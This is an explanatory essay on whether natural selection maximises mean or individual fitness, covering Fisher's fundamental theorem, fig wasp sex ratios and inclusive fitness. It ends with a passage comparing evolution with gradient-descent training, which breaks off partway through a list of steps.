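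Sewall Wright gave this expectation its best-known image in 1932, the adaptive landscape. In the textbook version, each point on the ground is a set of allele frequencies, and the height of the ground is the population's mean fitness at those frequencies. Selection moves the population uphill to the nearest peak. (In "survival of the flattest", height meant the fitness of a single genotype instead.)

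### Four claims about maximisation

Wright's image combines a claim about where populations stop with a claim about which way they move. The philosopher Jonathan Birch separates the two and adds a version of each for individuals. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016), labels the four claims as follows:

| | At equilibrium | During change |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness of the population | MAX-A: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum | MAX-B: away from equilibrium, selection reliably moves a population towards higher mean fitness |
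| Fitness of individuals | MAX-C: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the fittest phenotype available to it | MAX-D: away from equilibrium, selection reliably moves a population towards the point where every organism has that phenotype |

None of the claims implies another. A population could always move uphill and still stop halfway up a slope, which would make MAX-B true and MAX-A false. In a companion article, *Fitness maximization*, Birch attributes some of the long argument over adaptationism to a failure to distinguish the four claims. The next section deals with individuals, so only MAX-A and MAX-B matter here.

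### One gene with constant fitnesses

Both claims about mean fitness are true in a simple model. A single gene affects fitness, individuals mate at random, and genotypes differ only in their chance of surviving to breed, which never changes. Let p be the frequency of allele A and w̄ the mean fitness. The change in p over one generation is

Δp = [p(1−p)/2w̄] × dw̄/dp

The last factor is the slope of the landscape, and the factors before it are positive. Allele A therefore becomes more common exactly when a higher frequency of A would raise mean fitness. Mathematicians proved in 1959 that mean fitness never falls in this model and that the stable equilibria are the peaks of the landscape.

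The sickle-cell allele is the standard example. In places with malaria, people with one copy have some protection against the disease, while people with two copies develop sickle-cell anaemia. Suppose fitness is 0.9 with no copies, 1 with one copy and 0.2 with two. The allele settles at a frequency of 1/9, where mean fitness is 0.911, and any other frequency gives a lower mean. At that frequency, about 79 per cent of people have no protection and about 1 per cent have anaemia. MAX-A holds but MAX-C fails, unless one adopts a stricter definition of a stable equilibrium. Everyone would have some protection if everyone had one copy, but a quarter of their children would then inherit two copies.

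A population in this model can also stop at a low peak. If AA has a fitness of 1.1, Aa 0.9 and aa 1, allele A disappears whenever its frequency starts below one third, because most copies of A are then in Aa individuals. Mean fitness ends at 1, although 1.1 was possible. This doesn't contradict MAX-A or MAX-B, since mean fitness rose as far as it could without first falling.

*Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* points out that even when selection raises a population's average fitness, it doesn't usually take the steepest route up the adaptive landscape. The chapter gives this as a reason not to compare selection to an agent choosing the best way to reach a goal.

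### Two genes that interact

In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran studied a model in which two genes affect fitness. Deakin (1973), in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model*, lists Moran's three results: mean fitness does not depend on allele frequencies alone, a population's equilibria do not generally match the stationary points of the fitness landscape, and mean fitness can fall from one generation to the next.

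In an invented example, one population has only the alleles A and B, another has only a and b, and the two merge in equal numbers. An individual's fitness is 0.9 if its two alleles are identical for both genes, 1 if they differ for both, and 0.5 if they differ for only one.

After one round of random mating, a quarter of the offspring are AABB, half are AaBb and a quarter are aabb, so mean fitness is 0.95. The AaBb individuals are the fittest, but when they form eggs and sperm, recombination puts A with b and a with B. These combinations produce offspring such as AABb, with a fitness of 0.5. If the two genes are on different chromosomes, mean fitness falls to 0.78 in the next generation, then to 0.74 and 0.73, and settles at 0.725.

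All four alleles keep a frequency of one half throughout, so a landscape drawn over allele frequencies would need several heights at the same point. The population returns to the final state after a small disturbance. If the genes lie close together, so that AaBb parents put new combinations into only a tenth of their eggs and sperm, the population settles at 0.85 instead. That point is on a slope, since mean fitness would rise if the original combinations became slightly more common.

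Selection favours alleles whose current carriers reproduce more than others, but an allele that helped a parent may harm offspring who inherit it in a new combination with other genes. When the effect of one gene depends on another, which biologists call epistasis, fit parents do not necessarily have fit offspring.

Mean fitness can fall without a population becoming less well adapted in the everyday sense. Hastings (1987), in *Monotonic Change of the Mean Phenotype in Two-Locus Models*, analysed a group of symmetrical models in which selection favours an intermediate form. The average phenotype always moved closer to the best one, although mean fitness did not always rise.

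### When fitness depends on what others do

Mean fitness can also fall without recombination if an individual's fitness depends on how common its type is. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of cooperation, individuals meet in pairs. Two cooperators get 3 each, and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

Suppose that these payoffs are numbers of offspring, that each offspring is of its single parent's type, and that pairs form at random. If a fraction x of the population cooperates, a cooperator has 3x offspring on average and a defector has 5x + (1−x), or 1 + 4x. Defectors therefore have 1 + x more offspring than cooperators, whatever the value of x. The mean for the whole population is

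3x² + 5x(1−x) + (1−x)² = 1 + 3x − x²

Average fitness is 3 if everyone cooperates and 1 if nobody does. If 1 per cent of the population are defectors at the start, selection lowers it almost to 1 in 13 generations.

| Generation | Cooperators | Mean number of offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 2.99 |
| 5 | 88% | 2.87 |
| 8 | 58% | 2.40 |
| 10 | 25% | 1.70 |
| 13 | 0.2% | 1.01 |

The final state, in which all individuals are defectors, is stable because a cooperator among them has almost no offspring. This state also has the lowest mean fitness of any mixture of the two types.

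Selection lowers the mean because a defector gains by reducing its partner's payoff. If a defector and a cooperator instead shared their total payoff equally, with 2.5 each, the formula for the mean would be the same, but cooperators would have more offspring than defectors at every frequency, and selection would raise the mean from 1 to 3. Selection can therefore move one population uphill and another downhill on the same landscape.

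Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2017) explain in *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems* that mean fitness in models of this kind depends only on the two partners' combined payoff. If both partners always receive the same payoff, mean fitness never falls. This applies to the one-gene model with constant fitnesses, because both alleles in an individual receive that individual's fitness as their payoff.

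The shortfall is sometimes small. Bratus and colleagues also describe a cycle of three types, each of which helps the next to reproduce, at rates of 0.25, 0.3 and 0.35. The population settles at a stable mixture whose mean fitness is about 3 per cent below the maximum, and the mean can rise and fall before then. The counterexamples show that mean fitness doesn't have to rise in theory, but they don't show how often it falls in nature.

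### Stable points of lowest fitness

A population can also settle at a minimum of mean fitness while still containing a mixture of types. Suppose two types make up fractions x and 1−x of a population, mean fitness is 1 + (x − ½)², and the first type's fitness exceeds the second's by ½ − x. The rarer type then has the advantage, so selection brings the population to an equal mixture. Mean fitness is 1 at that mixture and 1.25 when only one type is present. According to Birch, a 1967 paper by Sacks had already shown that a stable equilibrium can be a fitness minimum.

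Researchers in adaptive dynamics, which models the slow evolution of traits through small mutations, think that such minima may help to split populations. In a hypothetical example, birds evolve medium-sized beaks because medium-sized seeds are the most common. Once nearly all the birds eat those seeds, the seeds become scarce, and birds with slightly smaller or larger beaks do better than the majority. The medium beak is now a local fitness minimum, although selection led the population to it. If mutants with other beak sizes appear, the population can divide into two groups that evolve in different directions. Biologists call the medium beak size in this example an evolutionary branching point, meaning a trait value that the population evolves towards but that mutants can then invade.

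In the prisoner's dilemma, selection is the only process that changes the frequencies of the two types, and that change lowers mean fitness. In none of these examples has another process outweighed a tendency of selection to raise mean fitness, as happens when drift fixes a harmful mutation or a steady supply of new mutations keeps mean fitness below its maximum. Nor have the populations stopped at a low fitness peak, because they are not on a peak.

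### Fisher's fundamental theorem

For decades, many biologists thought that a theorem by Ronald Fisher guaranteed that a population's mean fitness would rise. In 1930 he wrote that a population's fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness, and he compared this to the second law of thermodynamics. A variance can't be negative, so it seemed to follow that mean fitness can't fall. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* describes the theorem's influence as hard to overstate. W. D. Hamilton, for example, appealed to the idea in his original paper on kin selection.

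On this reading, the theorem is true of asexual organisms with constant fitnesses. If half of them leave one offspring each and half leave three, the mean fitness is 2 and the variance is 1. When generations are separate, the predicted increase in mean fitness is the variance divided by the mean, or 0.5. Three quarters of the next generation belong to the more fertile type, so the mean rises to 2.5, as predicted. But Moran's results and the prisoner's dilemma show that the theorem, read this way, does not hold in general.

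Fisher rejected Wright's use of his theorem, and in 1941 he constructed an example in which mean fitness falls. In *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, Price (1972) worked out what Fisher had meant, and Warren Ewens brought the explanation to the attention of population geneticists in 1989. The theorem is exactly true, but it concerns only part of the change in mean fitness.

Fisher used "genetic variance" to mean the additive genetic variance, which is the part of the variance in fitness that the average effects of alleles account for. An allele's average effect is roughly how much an individual's fitness would change, on average, if it had one more copy of the allele. More exactly, it is the slope of the best-fitting straight line when fitness is plotted against the number of copies.

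Let b be the average effect of each allele and p its frequency, with p′ the frequency in the next generation. For organisms with one copy of each gene, *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) divides the total change in mean fitness into two sums over all the alleles:

Δw̄ = Σ bΔp + Σ p′Δb

In the first sum, the frequencies change but the average effects, b, stay at their present values. Fisher's theorem is that this sum equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, divided by mean fitness if generations don't overlap. The second sum contains the effects of any change in b and can be negative.

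In generation 8 of the prisoner's dilemma, 58 per cent of the population cooperate. Cooperators average 1.74 offspring and defectors 3.32, so the population mean is 2.40. By the next generation, only 42 per cent cooperate. If each type still averaged the same number of offspring, the mean would rise by 0.25 to 2.66, as the theorem predicts (a variance of 0.61 divided by 2.40). But with fewer cooperators to exploit, defectors now average 2.68 offspring, and cooperators average 1.26. These lower averages reduce the mean by 0.57, so overall it falls from 2.40 to 2.08.

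In the example of the merged populations, no allele is better on average than its alternative. The additive variance is therefore zero, and so is the part of the change in mean fitness that Fisher's theorem describes, but mean fitness still falls from 0.95 to 0.78.

Fisher counted everything that alters the average effects as a change in the environment, including changes in the weather, in competing species, in how common other alleles are and in how alleles combine. Price concluded that selection always improves a population's fitness for the conditions of an instant earlier. Because the conditions keep changing, he thought that mean fitness was about as likely to fall under selection as to rise, though he didn't measure this. Fisher had reasoned that a population would overrun the earth if its birth rate stayed well above its death rate, and die out if it stayed well below, so the long-term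 change in mean fitness must be close to zero.

### Does the theorem rescue hill-climbing?

Birch rejects the argument that selection always pushes average fitness up and that environmental changes hide the effect, because selection itself causes some of those changes. Defectors in generation 9 have fewer offspring than those in generation 8 only because selection has made defectors more common. Anyone who attributes the rise of 0.25 to selection must therefore attribute the fall of 0.57 to it too.

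Samir Okasha has suggested a more careful version, in which the theorem describes selection acting in a constant environment. For this to work, "environment" must include the frequencies of other alleles and their combinations, which makes some sense from the point of view of a single gene. Birch replies that the claim is then empty in the cases that matter, because when fitness depends on frequency or on interactions between alleles, selection can't act without changing that environment. The claim has content only in the remaining cases, where MAX-B was already known to hold.

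Alan Grafen gives the best defence of Fisher in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2018), where he argues that a measure of selection should leave out some causes of change in mean fitness. He uses an example from Ewens and Lessard's *On the interpretation and relevance of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2015). A population has the genotypes A1A1, A1A2 and A2A2 in the proportions 20, 40 and 40 per cent, with fitnesses of 1.2, 1 and 0.9. In one generation, selection raises the frequency of A1 from 0.40 to 0.44, however the organisms mate. Yet mean fitness rises by only 0.007 if they mate at random, and by 0.022 if they fertilise themselves. The part of the change that Fisher's theorem measures is 0.011 in both cases.

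The totals differ because self-fertilisation turns some A1A2 families into A1A1 and A2A2, whose average fitness is higher. The same reshuffling could change the average height of a population in which every genotype had equal fitness, so Grafen does not count it as selection. This reasoning answers the example of the merged populations well, where recombination broke up the successful combinations.

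Grafen's answer to the prisoner's dilemma would have to be different, because nothing is reshuffled there. He holds that selection acts without foresight, so one should measure it by the conditions at the moment it acts and treat the effect of its results on the next generation's fitness as a separate matter. He adds that if limited space keeps the population at a constant size, mean fitness is always 1, yet adaptations spread just as they would in a growing population. On his view, the total change in mean fitness is the wrong thing to look at.

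Grafen makes a good case that Fisher's quantity measures the immediate effect of selection. But his defence doesn't support MAX-B, since he accepts that mean fitness may stay the same or fall, and he explicitly leaves fitness maximisation for another occasion. He and Birch mostly disagree about which changes to attribute to selection, not about what happens to mean fitness. Ewens and Lessard also disputed Grafen's interpretation, in *The left-hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2019). Ewens instead thinks the theorem is useful because it identifies the part of the change that we can calculate without knowing who mates with whom.

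The dispute over whether selection raises average fitness may stem partly from a false comparison. Frank (2011), in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, argues that Wright's and Fisher's theories are not rivals because they can't be measured against each other. Wright wanted a detailed model of how real populations change over time. Fisher's theorem divides up the change at a single moment, and it can't predict where a population will end up without knowledge of how the average effects of genes will change.

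Price admired the generality of Fisher's fundamental theorem but was disappointed that its standard of fitness keeps shifting. He hoped someone would find a deeper definition of fitness, with a fixed standard, and explain when it increases. Iwasa's free fitness never falls, but this result assumes that each genotype's fitness is constant. *The invariance and non-decreasing expectation of an evolutionary path characteristic* (2025) is an attempt to find a quantity that also covers frequency-dependent selection, and its result is for weak selection.

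## Whether organisms behave as if they maximised fitness

Even when selection in a prisoner's dilemma reduces a population's average fitness to its minimum, each defector leaves more offspring than a cooperator would in its place. Individuals may therefore do the best they can for themselves while the population does badly. Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour affects survival and reproduction, usually assume that individuals do this, and treat an animal as if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. They claim that selection tends to give organisms the traits that a rational agent with that aim would have chosen from those available, not that a wasp or an oak has the aim itself.

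The method relies on what Alan Grafen named the "phenotypic gambit", a bet that biologists can explain a trait without knowing the genes behind it. For most behaviour in most species, nobody knows those genes. Birch considers the bet a good source of hypotheses, but he would not call one knowledge until biologists have checked that the genetics allows it.

### Sex ratios in fig wasps

The method's best-known success concerns the ratio of sons to daughters. Ronald Fisher explained why most species have about equal numbers of each. If males are rare, the average male has more offspring than the average female, so mothers who have extra sons get more grandchildren. That advantage disappears when the numbers are equal. *Beyond sex allocation*, a review of parasitoid wasps, describes how W. D. Hamilton extended Fisher's principle to animals that mate where they were born.

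In fig wasps, one or a few mated females, called foundresses, crawl into a fig and lay their eggs. The offspring mate inside the fig, and the young females then fly off to find other figs. If there is only one foundress, her sons compete only with each other to mate with their sisters. She needs just enough sons to mate with all her daughters and chew an exit hole, and any more are wasted.

Suppose n foundresses lay equal numbers of eggs in a fig. One of them makes a fraction x of her eggs male, and the others make a fraction m of theirs male. Her reproductive success is then proportional to

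W = (1 − x) + [x / (x + (n−1)m)] × [(1 − x) + (n−1)(1−m)]

Her daughters contribute 1 − x. Her sons contribute their share of all the males in the fig, multiplied by the number of females available to them. A ratio is stable if no foundress can gain by departing from it, so W must be largest when x = m. Setting the slope to zero at that point gives

m = (n − 1)/2n

Inbreeding slightly lowers the predicted share of sons in wasps, because it makes mothers more closely related to their daughters but not to their sons. If the harmonic mean number of foundresses per fig is two, the predicted share falls by a seventh. The table compares both predictions with the typical figures in *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps*.

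| Foundresses | Predicted sons, simple formula | Predicted sons, with inbreeding | Typical observed sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Just enough to mate | Just enough to mate | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 32% | 40% |

The match is impressive, but these rounded figures overstate it. *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* (Greeff and Kjellberg, 2022) assembles 36 data sets on 25 species. The share of sons nearly always rose with the number of foundresses, but generally by less than the theory predicts. The paper also discusses Steven Orzack's criticism that the theory concerns what each mother does, while many studies report only averages. An average of 25 per cent sons could come from some mothers at 10 per cent and others at 40. Deaths before adulthood add to the uncertainty, because the theory concerns eggs and researchers usually count adults.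 In one species, about 23 per cent of males die during development, against less than 7 per cent of females.

Greeff and Kjellberg's calculations suggest why the broad pattern fits better than the details. If everyone else has equal numbers of sons and daughters, a lone foundress who has only 10 per cent sons raises her fitness by 80 per cent. Fine adjustments raise fitness far less. When two foundresses share a fig and each lays 210 eggs, the best number of sons for each is 45, but having anywhere from 42 to 48 lowers her fitness by at most about 0.1 per cent. A small change in the other female's clutch also moves the optimum.

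The wasps achieve much of the adjustment by laying mostly sons first and then mostly daughters. Suppose a female lays 10 sons and then only daughters. If she lays 100 eggs, 10 per cent are sons. If rivals get in her way and she lays only 40, the share is 25 per cent, and with 25 eggs it is 40 per cent, so the share rises without her having to count her rivals. This doesn't explain all of the adjustment, since females of at least two species lay more sons when other foundresses are present, even if researchers have prevented the others from producing offspring.

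Some wasps have even fewer sons than Hamilton's theory predicts. *Cooperative interactions among females can lead to even more extraordinary sex ratios* (Iritani, West and Abe, 2021) showed mathematically that cooperation between related females could favour this. Such extensions are reasonable if researchers then test them separately. If they only adjust the model after each mismatch with the data, the "as if" claim becomes very hard to refute.

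### Formal Darwinism

Grafen has tried to justify the method for organisms in general. His Formal Darwinism project uses the Price equation to describe changes in gene frequency and borrows a description of optimal choice from economics. An optimisation problem has a set of feasible phenotypes and a quantity to maximise, called the maximand. For organisms that don't interact, Grafen's maximand is an individual's expected number of offspring relative to the population average.

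He connects the two descriptions with two special terms. There is "scope for selection" if fitness differences could change the average of some heritable score, whether or not any real gene corresponds to it. There is "potential for positive selection" if a feasible phenotype would be favoured were it present. Grafen proves four links:

- If every individual has the best feasible phenotype, there is neither scope nor potential.
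- If all individuals fall short of the best by the same amount, there is potential but no scope.
- If individuals differ in the maximand, there is scope, and each allele's frequency changes by its covariance with the maximand.
- If there is neither scope nor potential, every individual has the best feasible phenotype.

The last link follows from the others. If some individuals lack the best phenotype, either all individuals fall equally short, which leaves potential for selection, or some do better than others, which leaves scope for selection.

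The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that parents pass on their alleles fairly, and that all individuals face the same problem. The original proofs also excluded social behaviour and cases where an individual's fitness depends on what others do. Grafen later extended the links to social behaviour, but Birch describes the work on frequency dependence as largely unfinished.

### Why the sickle-cell case is awkward

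The sickle-cell example from the previous section shows how little we can infer from the links about where a population ends up. The fitnesses are again 0.9, 1 and 0.2 for people with no, one and two copies of the sickle allele. If the allele's frequency is q, the average fitness of its bearers, counted once per copy, is (1 − q) + 0.2q, and the average for the normal allele is 0.9(1 − q) + q. The two are equal at q = 1/9, or about 11 per cent, so the allele settles there, leaving about 80 per cent of people without the best phenotype.

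Gene frequencies are stable at this point, yet Grafen's links still hold. Because people differ in fitness, an imaginary allele that protected everyone would spread, which counts as scope for selection. If instead everyone has exactly one copy of the actual allele, all have the best phenotype, so there is neither scope nor potential. But half of their children won't have that phenotype, and mean fitness falls from 1 to 0.775. Birch concludes that the absence of scope and potential is neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable equilibrium. Grafen admits that the links seem "to contain an element of evasion" in such cases.

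Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, point out that behavioural ecologists need development to allow a wide enough range of phenotypes and genetics to allow the best of them to spread through the whole population. The links guarantee neither, and would hold even if genetic obstacles were everywhere and hardly any organism was well designed. Grafen calls cases like sickle-cell exceptional. Okasha and Paternotte agree that the success of behavioural ecology may show this, but then the support for the "as if" claim comes from that success rather than from the links.

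Birch adds that each change can favour the fitter type without the changes adding up to an improvement. Male side-blotched lizards, for example, have three mating strategies that beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors, so each can spread in turn and then decline.

These objections seem to show that the links can't guarantee that organisms are well designed. But Okasha and Paternotte suggest using the links instead as conditions that any good definition of fitness should satisfy. Birch is also more sympathetic in a later article, where he interprets Grafen as having defined an unusual kind of equilibrium at which individuals are optimal. He leaves open whether populations tend to reach it.

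### The streetcar

Peter Hammerstein's reply to cases like sickle-cell relies on mutation, which Grafen leaves out. He compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops, determined by genetic details, before its final one. At the final stop, no feasible mutant can do better, and the population is at a Nash equilibrium, where no individual could gain by changing its behaviour while the others keep theirs.

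On this view, the sickle-cell equilibrium is temporary. Suppose a new allele gave full protection from malaria without causing anaemia, whichever allele it was paired with. Its bearers would have a fitness of 1, compared with a population average of 0.911. By the fixation formula given earlier, a single copy would have nearly a one-in-five chance of taking over a large population. If it did, everyone would have the best phenotype.

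But such a mutation has to arise, and malaria has to remain a danger while the mutation spreads. Birch quotes Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman's condition that selection on the trait must stay the same during the slow moves from stop to stop. They expect only a short-term equilibrium in a population that has recently colonised a new habitat. Hammerstein's theory describes the last stop well, but it can't show that any living species has reached it. The last stop isn't necessarily good for the population either, since universal defection in the prisoner's dilemma is also a Nash equilibrium.

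### What would organisms be maximising?

Even when a population has reached an evolutionarily stable state, organisms don't always behave as if they maximised their expected number of offspring. Suppose a desert plant's seeds can either sprout or wait for another year. A seed that sprouts leaves six seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, while a dormant seed always survives. If good and bad years are equally likely, sprouting yields three seeds on average and waiting yields one. Yet a type whose seeds always sprout dies out in the first bad year.

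If a fraction g of a type's seeds sprout, the type multiplies by 1 + 5g in a good year and by 1 − g in a bad one. The product of these factors is largest when g = 0.4, and the type then grows by a factor of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 over the two years. Selection therefore favours the highest long-run growth rate, even though most of the seeds stay dormant and so have fewer expected offspring than if they sprouted.

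Grafen deals with this by using relative fitness. In a population where 40 per cent of seeds sprout, numbers triple in good years and fall to 0.6 times their previous level in bad ones. A sprouting seed has a relative fitness of 6/3 = 2 in good years and 0 in bad ones, which averages 1. A dormant seed has 1/3 in good years and 1/0.6 in bad ones, which also averages 1. Each offspring counts for more in bad years because it makes up a larger share of the population. Each seed can then be said to do as well as possible, but only by a measure that depends on what all the other seeds do.

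Relatives make matters more complicated. A sterile termite worker has no offspring, so it can't be maximising their number. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, defend the usual answer, which is inclusive fitness. This counts an individual's effects on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives, weighted by relatedness. Hamilton's rule states that selection favours a costly act of help if

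rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper in offspring, b the benefit to the recipient, and r their relatedness. An animal that gives up one offspring so that a full sibling can raise three more satisfies the rule, because ½ × 3 is greater than 1.

Inclusive fitness must count each offspring only once. If a bird helps at its parents' nest and later receives help itself, the help it receives counts towards its helpers' inclusive fitness, not its own. Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions think leaving out received help produces absurd results. They imagine a species that breeds in pairs, in which one member helps and the other has two offspring. If an individual gets no credit for offspring it could raise only with help, reproducing is worth 0 and helping is worth 2r, so everyone should try to help. They therefore propose "folk inclusive fitness", which also counts the effects an individual receives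 from others.

Wild and West reply that inclusive fitness excludes only help that departs from the population average. In the imagined species, help is normal, so reproducing is worth 2 and helping 2r. An individual should then prefer to reproduce unless its partner is a clone. This answers the example but also shows how easily even specialists can misapply the measure.

The more serious limits of inclusive fitness concern its generality. Wild and West's formula for animals leaving their birthplace assumes weak selection, meaning that individuals differ only slightly in the trait. In 2015, Laurent Lehmann, Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull studied populations divided into local groups and found no simple, general quantity that individuals would always appear to maximise, because a gene's success depends on effects that last for many generations. When selection was weak, however, individuals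 behaved as if maximising a weighted sum of their own and others' payoffs.

Hamilton's rule also becomes less informative when benefits don't simply add up. Suppose r = ¼, and a helper loses one offspring while its partner gains two. The rule predicts that helping will not spread. But if each helper gains one extra offspring when two helpers meet, helping spreads once more than a third of the population helps. Recalculating b and c at every frequency makes the rule give the right answer, but b and c then no longer describe fixed effects of helping.

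van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, makes this point in general. He derives many versions of the rule, all of them correct for any population, and argues that a version is meaningful only if its underlying model fits the case. A good sign is that the quantities it treats as constants really are constant. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a commentary on his paper, adds that his method doesn't predict the outcome of selection either.

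Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, accept that other quantities, such as the number of offspring, predict gene frequencies in a wider range of models than inclusive fitness does. They keep inclusive fitness because it helps biologists work out what social behaviour is for. Birch (2019), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Criterion for Improvement*, likewise separates predicting gene frequencies from judging whether a phenotype has improved. This defence is sensible, but it supports only the approximate claim that organisms behave as if they maximised inclusive fitness, not a universal law.

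### Does an organism have one goal?

We can speak of what an organism maximises only if we also assume that its parts serve the same end. Samir Okasha calls this condition unity of purpose. An organism resembles an agent with a goal only if its traits evolved because they contributed to a single overall aim.

The t-haplotype, a variant stretch of chromosome in house mice, breaks this condition. A male with one copy passes it to about 90 per cent of his offspring, instead of the usual half, because it disables sperm that lack it. Embryos with two copies of some versions die. If it had no other effects and mice mated at random, a t-haplotype of this kind would spread until two thirds of adults carried it and a fifth of all embryos died. (Wild mice carry it less often than that, and biologists still debate why.)

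The damage to the other sperm helps the t-haplotype but harms most of the mouse's other genes. Genes elsewhere in the genome that stopped the damage could also spread, so selection can favour opposing traits in the same mouse, and there is no single goal that the mouse is "trying" to achieve.

The genes in an animal's cells usually benefit from the same things, because each allele normally has an equal chance of entering an egg or sperm. Grafen's assumption of fair inheritance thus excludes the t-haplotype. Similarly, *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* reports Gardner and Grafen's argument that a social group can count as a purposive whole only where competition within it is negligible and its members' interests align. Treating an animal as having a single goal is a good approximation for most traits of most animals, but it depends on arrangements that themselves had to evolve.

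### Adaptation-executers

An organism can have unity of purpose without representing that purpose. In 1992 John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, wrote that individual organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation here is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors to reproduce. The organism carries out the behaviour the trait produces, whether or not that behaviour still helps it to reproduce.

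Eliezer Yudkowsky develops the idea in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. Human taste buds respond to ice cream now as they responded to sugar and fat when calories were scarce. Someone deliberately maximising their genetic fitness would never eat a cookie unless they were starving. Yudkowsky compares an adaptation to a screwdriver. The designer had a purpose, but the metal doesn't contain it, and a Phillips screwdriver won't change shape to fit a flat-head screw. Similarly, past reproduction explains why taste buds exist, but a taste bud is only a sensor connected to circuits that make some foods rewarding.

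Fig wasps show the same thing in a simpler animal. Greeff and Kjellberg describe an experiment in which researchers took females out of one fig and let them enter another, which females of that species don't naturally do. In the new fig, the females started again with mostly sons. The result indicated that this behaviour came from a rule the wasps already had and did not evolve as a response to changing figs.

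Critics object that executing adaptations and maximising fitness are compatible descriptions. A chess program only executes instructions, yet it is useful to say that it tries to win. The first description explains how the behaviour happens, and the second explains why it exists. The objection is partly right, and the two descriptions may predict almost the same behaviour under the conditions in which a trait evolved, but their predictions differ when conditions change. A chess program evaluates positions nobody has seen before and chooses its moves accordingly. An animal that represented fitness as its goal would likewise look for new ways to reproduce and give up old habits that had stopped working.

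Contraception is a clearer test than diet, because people understand its effect on reproduction. Most people want sex, affection and perhaps a few children, and contraception lets them have these without the large families they might otherwise have. Very few men see donating to a sperm bank as a major opportunity, even though it could give them more biological children.

In 2012, Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson found that Swedes who had fewer children also had fewer descendants overall, though those descendants had better education and higher incomes. They used records of 14,000 people born between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants over four generations to test whether parents with small families end up with more grandchildren and great-grandchildren because they invest more in each child.

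## How learning algorithms resemble evolution and where they differ

People who train a neural network choose what the training should improve, whereas biologists have to infer what selection favours from which organisms reproduce. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as a label. The training objective is usually a loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are, and a learning algorithm changes the parameters to lower it.

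### Gradient descent

Most training uses some form of gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm calculates how much the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient. The algorithm then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

Δθ = −η × (gradient of the loss)

Here θ stands for the parameters, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

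Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and predicts θ for each of two examples, whose correct values are 2 and 4. The loss is the average squared error, which is lowest at θ = 3 and has a slope of 2(θ − 3). If θ starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, the first step takes it to 0.6 and the second to 1.08. The loss falls from 10 to 6.76 and then to 4.69.

A real training set may contain billions of examples, so calculating the exact gradient at every step would take too long. Stochastic gradient descent estimates it from a small random sample of examples, called a batch. In the case above, with a batch of one, the slope at θ = 3 is either 2 or −2, depending on which example the algorithm draws, so θ moves to 2.8 or 3.2. It never settles, and in the long run it is typically about 0.33 from the best value, or about 0.1 with a learning rate of 0.01.

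### Frank's equation for a single step

In his 2025 paper on the Price equation, Frank writes a step of evolution and a step of training in the same form:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

In evolution, θ stands for the average traits of a population.

| Term | In evolution | In training |
|---|---|---|
| f, the force | The slope of fitness against each trait | The slope of the loss against each parameter, with its sign reversed |
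| M, the metric | How much the traits vary, and how they vary together | The learning rate, which some algorithms adjust for each parameter |
| b, the bias | Changes between parents and offspring, such as biased mutation | Changes that don't come from the current slope, such as momentum |
| ξ, the noise | Genetic drift | Chance in which examples a batch contains |

(Genetic drift belongs in ξ only if one calculates f from expected rather than realised fitness.)

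The same force can produce different changes under different metrics. Suppose a bird's relative fitness rises by 0.1 for each extra millimetre of beak and does not depend on its wings. If beak length has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with wing length, selection lengthens the average beak by 0.1 mm and the average wing by 0.05 mm. If all the beaks were the same length, neither would change. In plain gradient descent, the metric M is the learning rate, so the slope for one parameter never affects the change in another. The widely used algorithm Adam takes smaller steps for parameters whose recent slopes have been large or erratic.

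Adam also has momentum, so it keeps moving partly in the direction of its earlier steps. Another common bias pulls every parameter towards zero. If that pull is 0.1θ and the force is 3 − θ, the parameter settles at about 2.73, even though the loss is lowest at 3.

Frank states that his equation is not an empirical hypothesis. It is a way of dividing almost any change into parts. The equation therefore can't show that evolution and training lead to similar results. Whether they do depends on what the four terms are in each case and how they change from step to step.

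*Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (Otwinowski and LaMont, 2019) describes a more specific similarity. In an infinite population with constant fitnesses and no mutation, selection changes the frequencies of types in the direction that raises mean fitness most steeply, if distance is measured by how much the distribution of types changes statistically. The population follows this gradient without anything calculating it, because fitter types leave more offspring. With an ordinary measure of distance, as noted earlier, selection doesn't usually take the steepest route.

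### When mutation and selection follow the gradient

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that a simple kind of mutation and selection can imitate gradient descent in a neural network. Their procedure keeps a single network and repeats three steps:

1. Add a small random number to every parameter. These numbers follow a bell curve with variance σ².
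2. Calculate the new loss.
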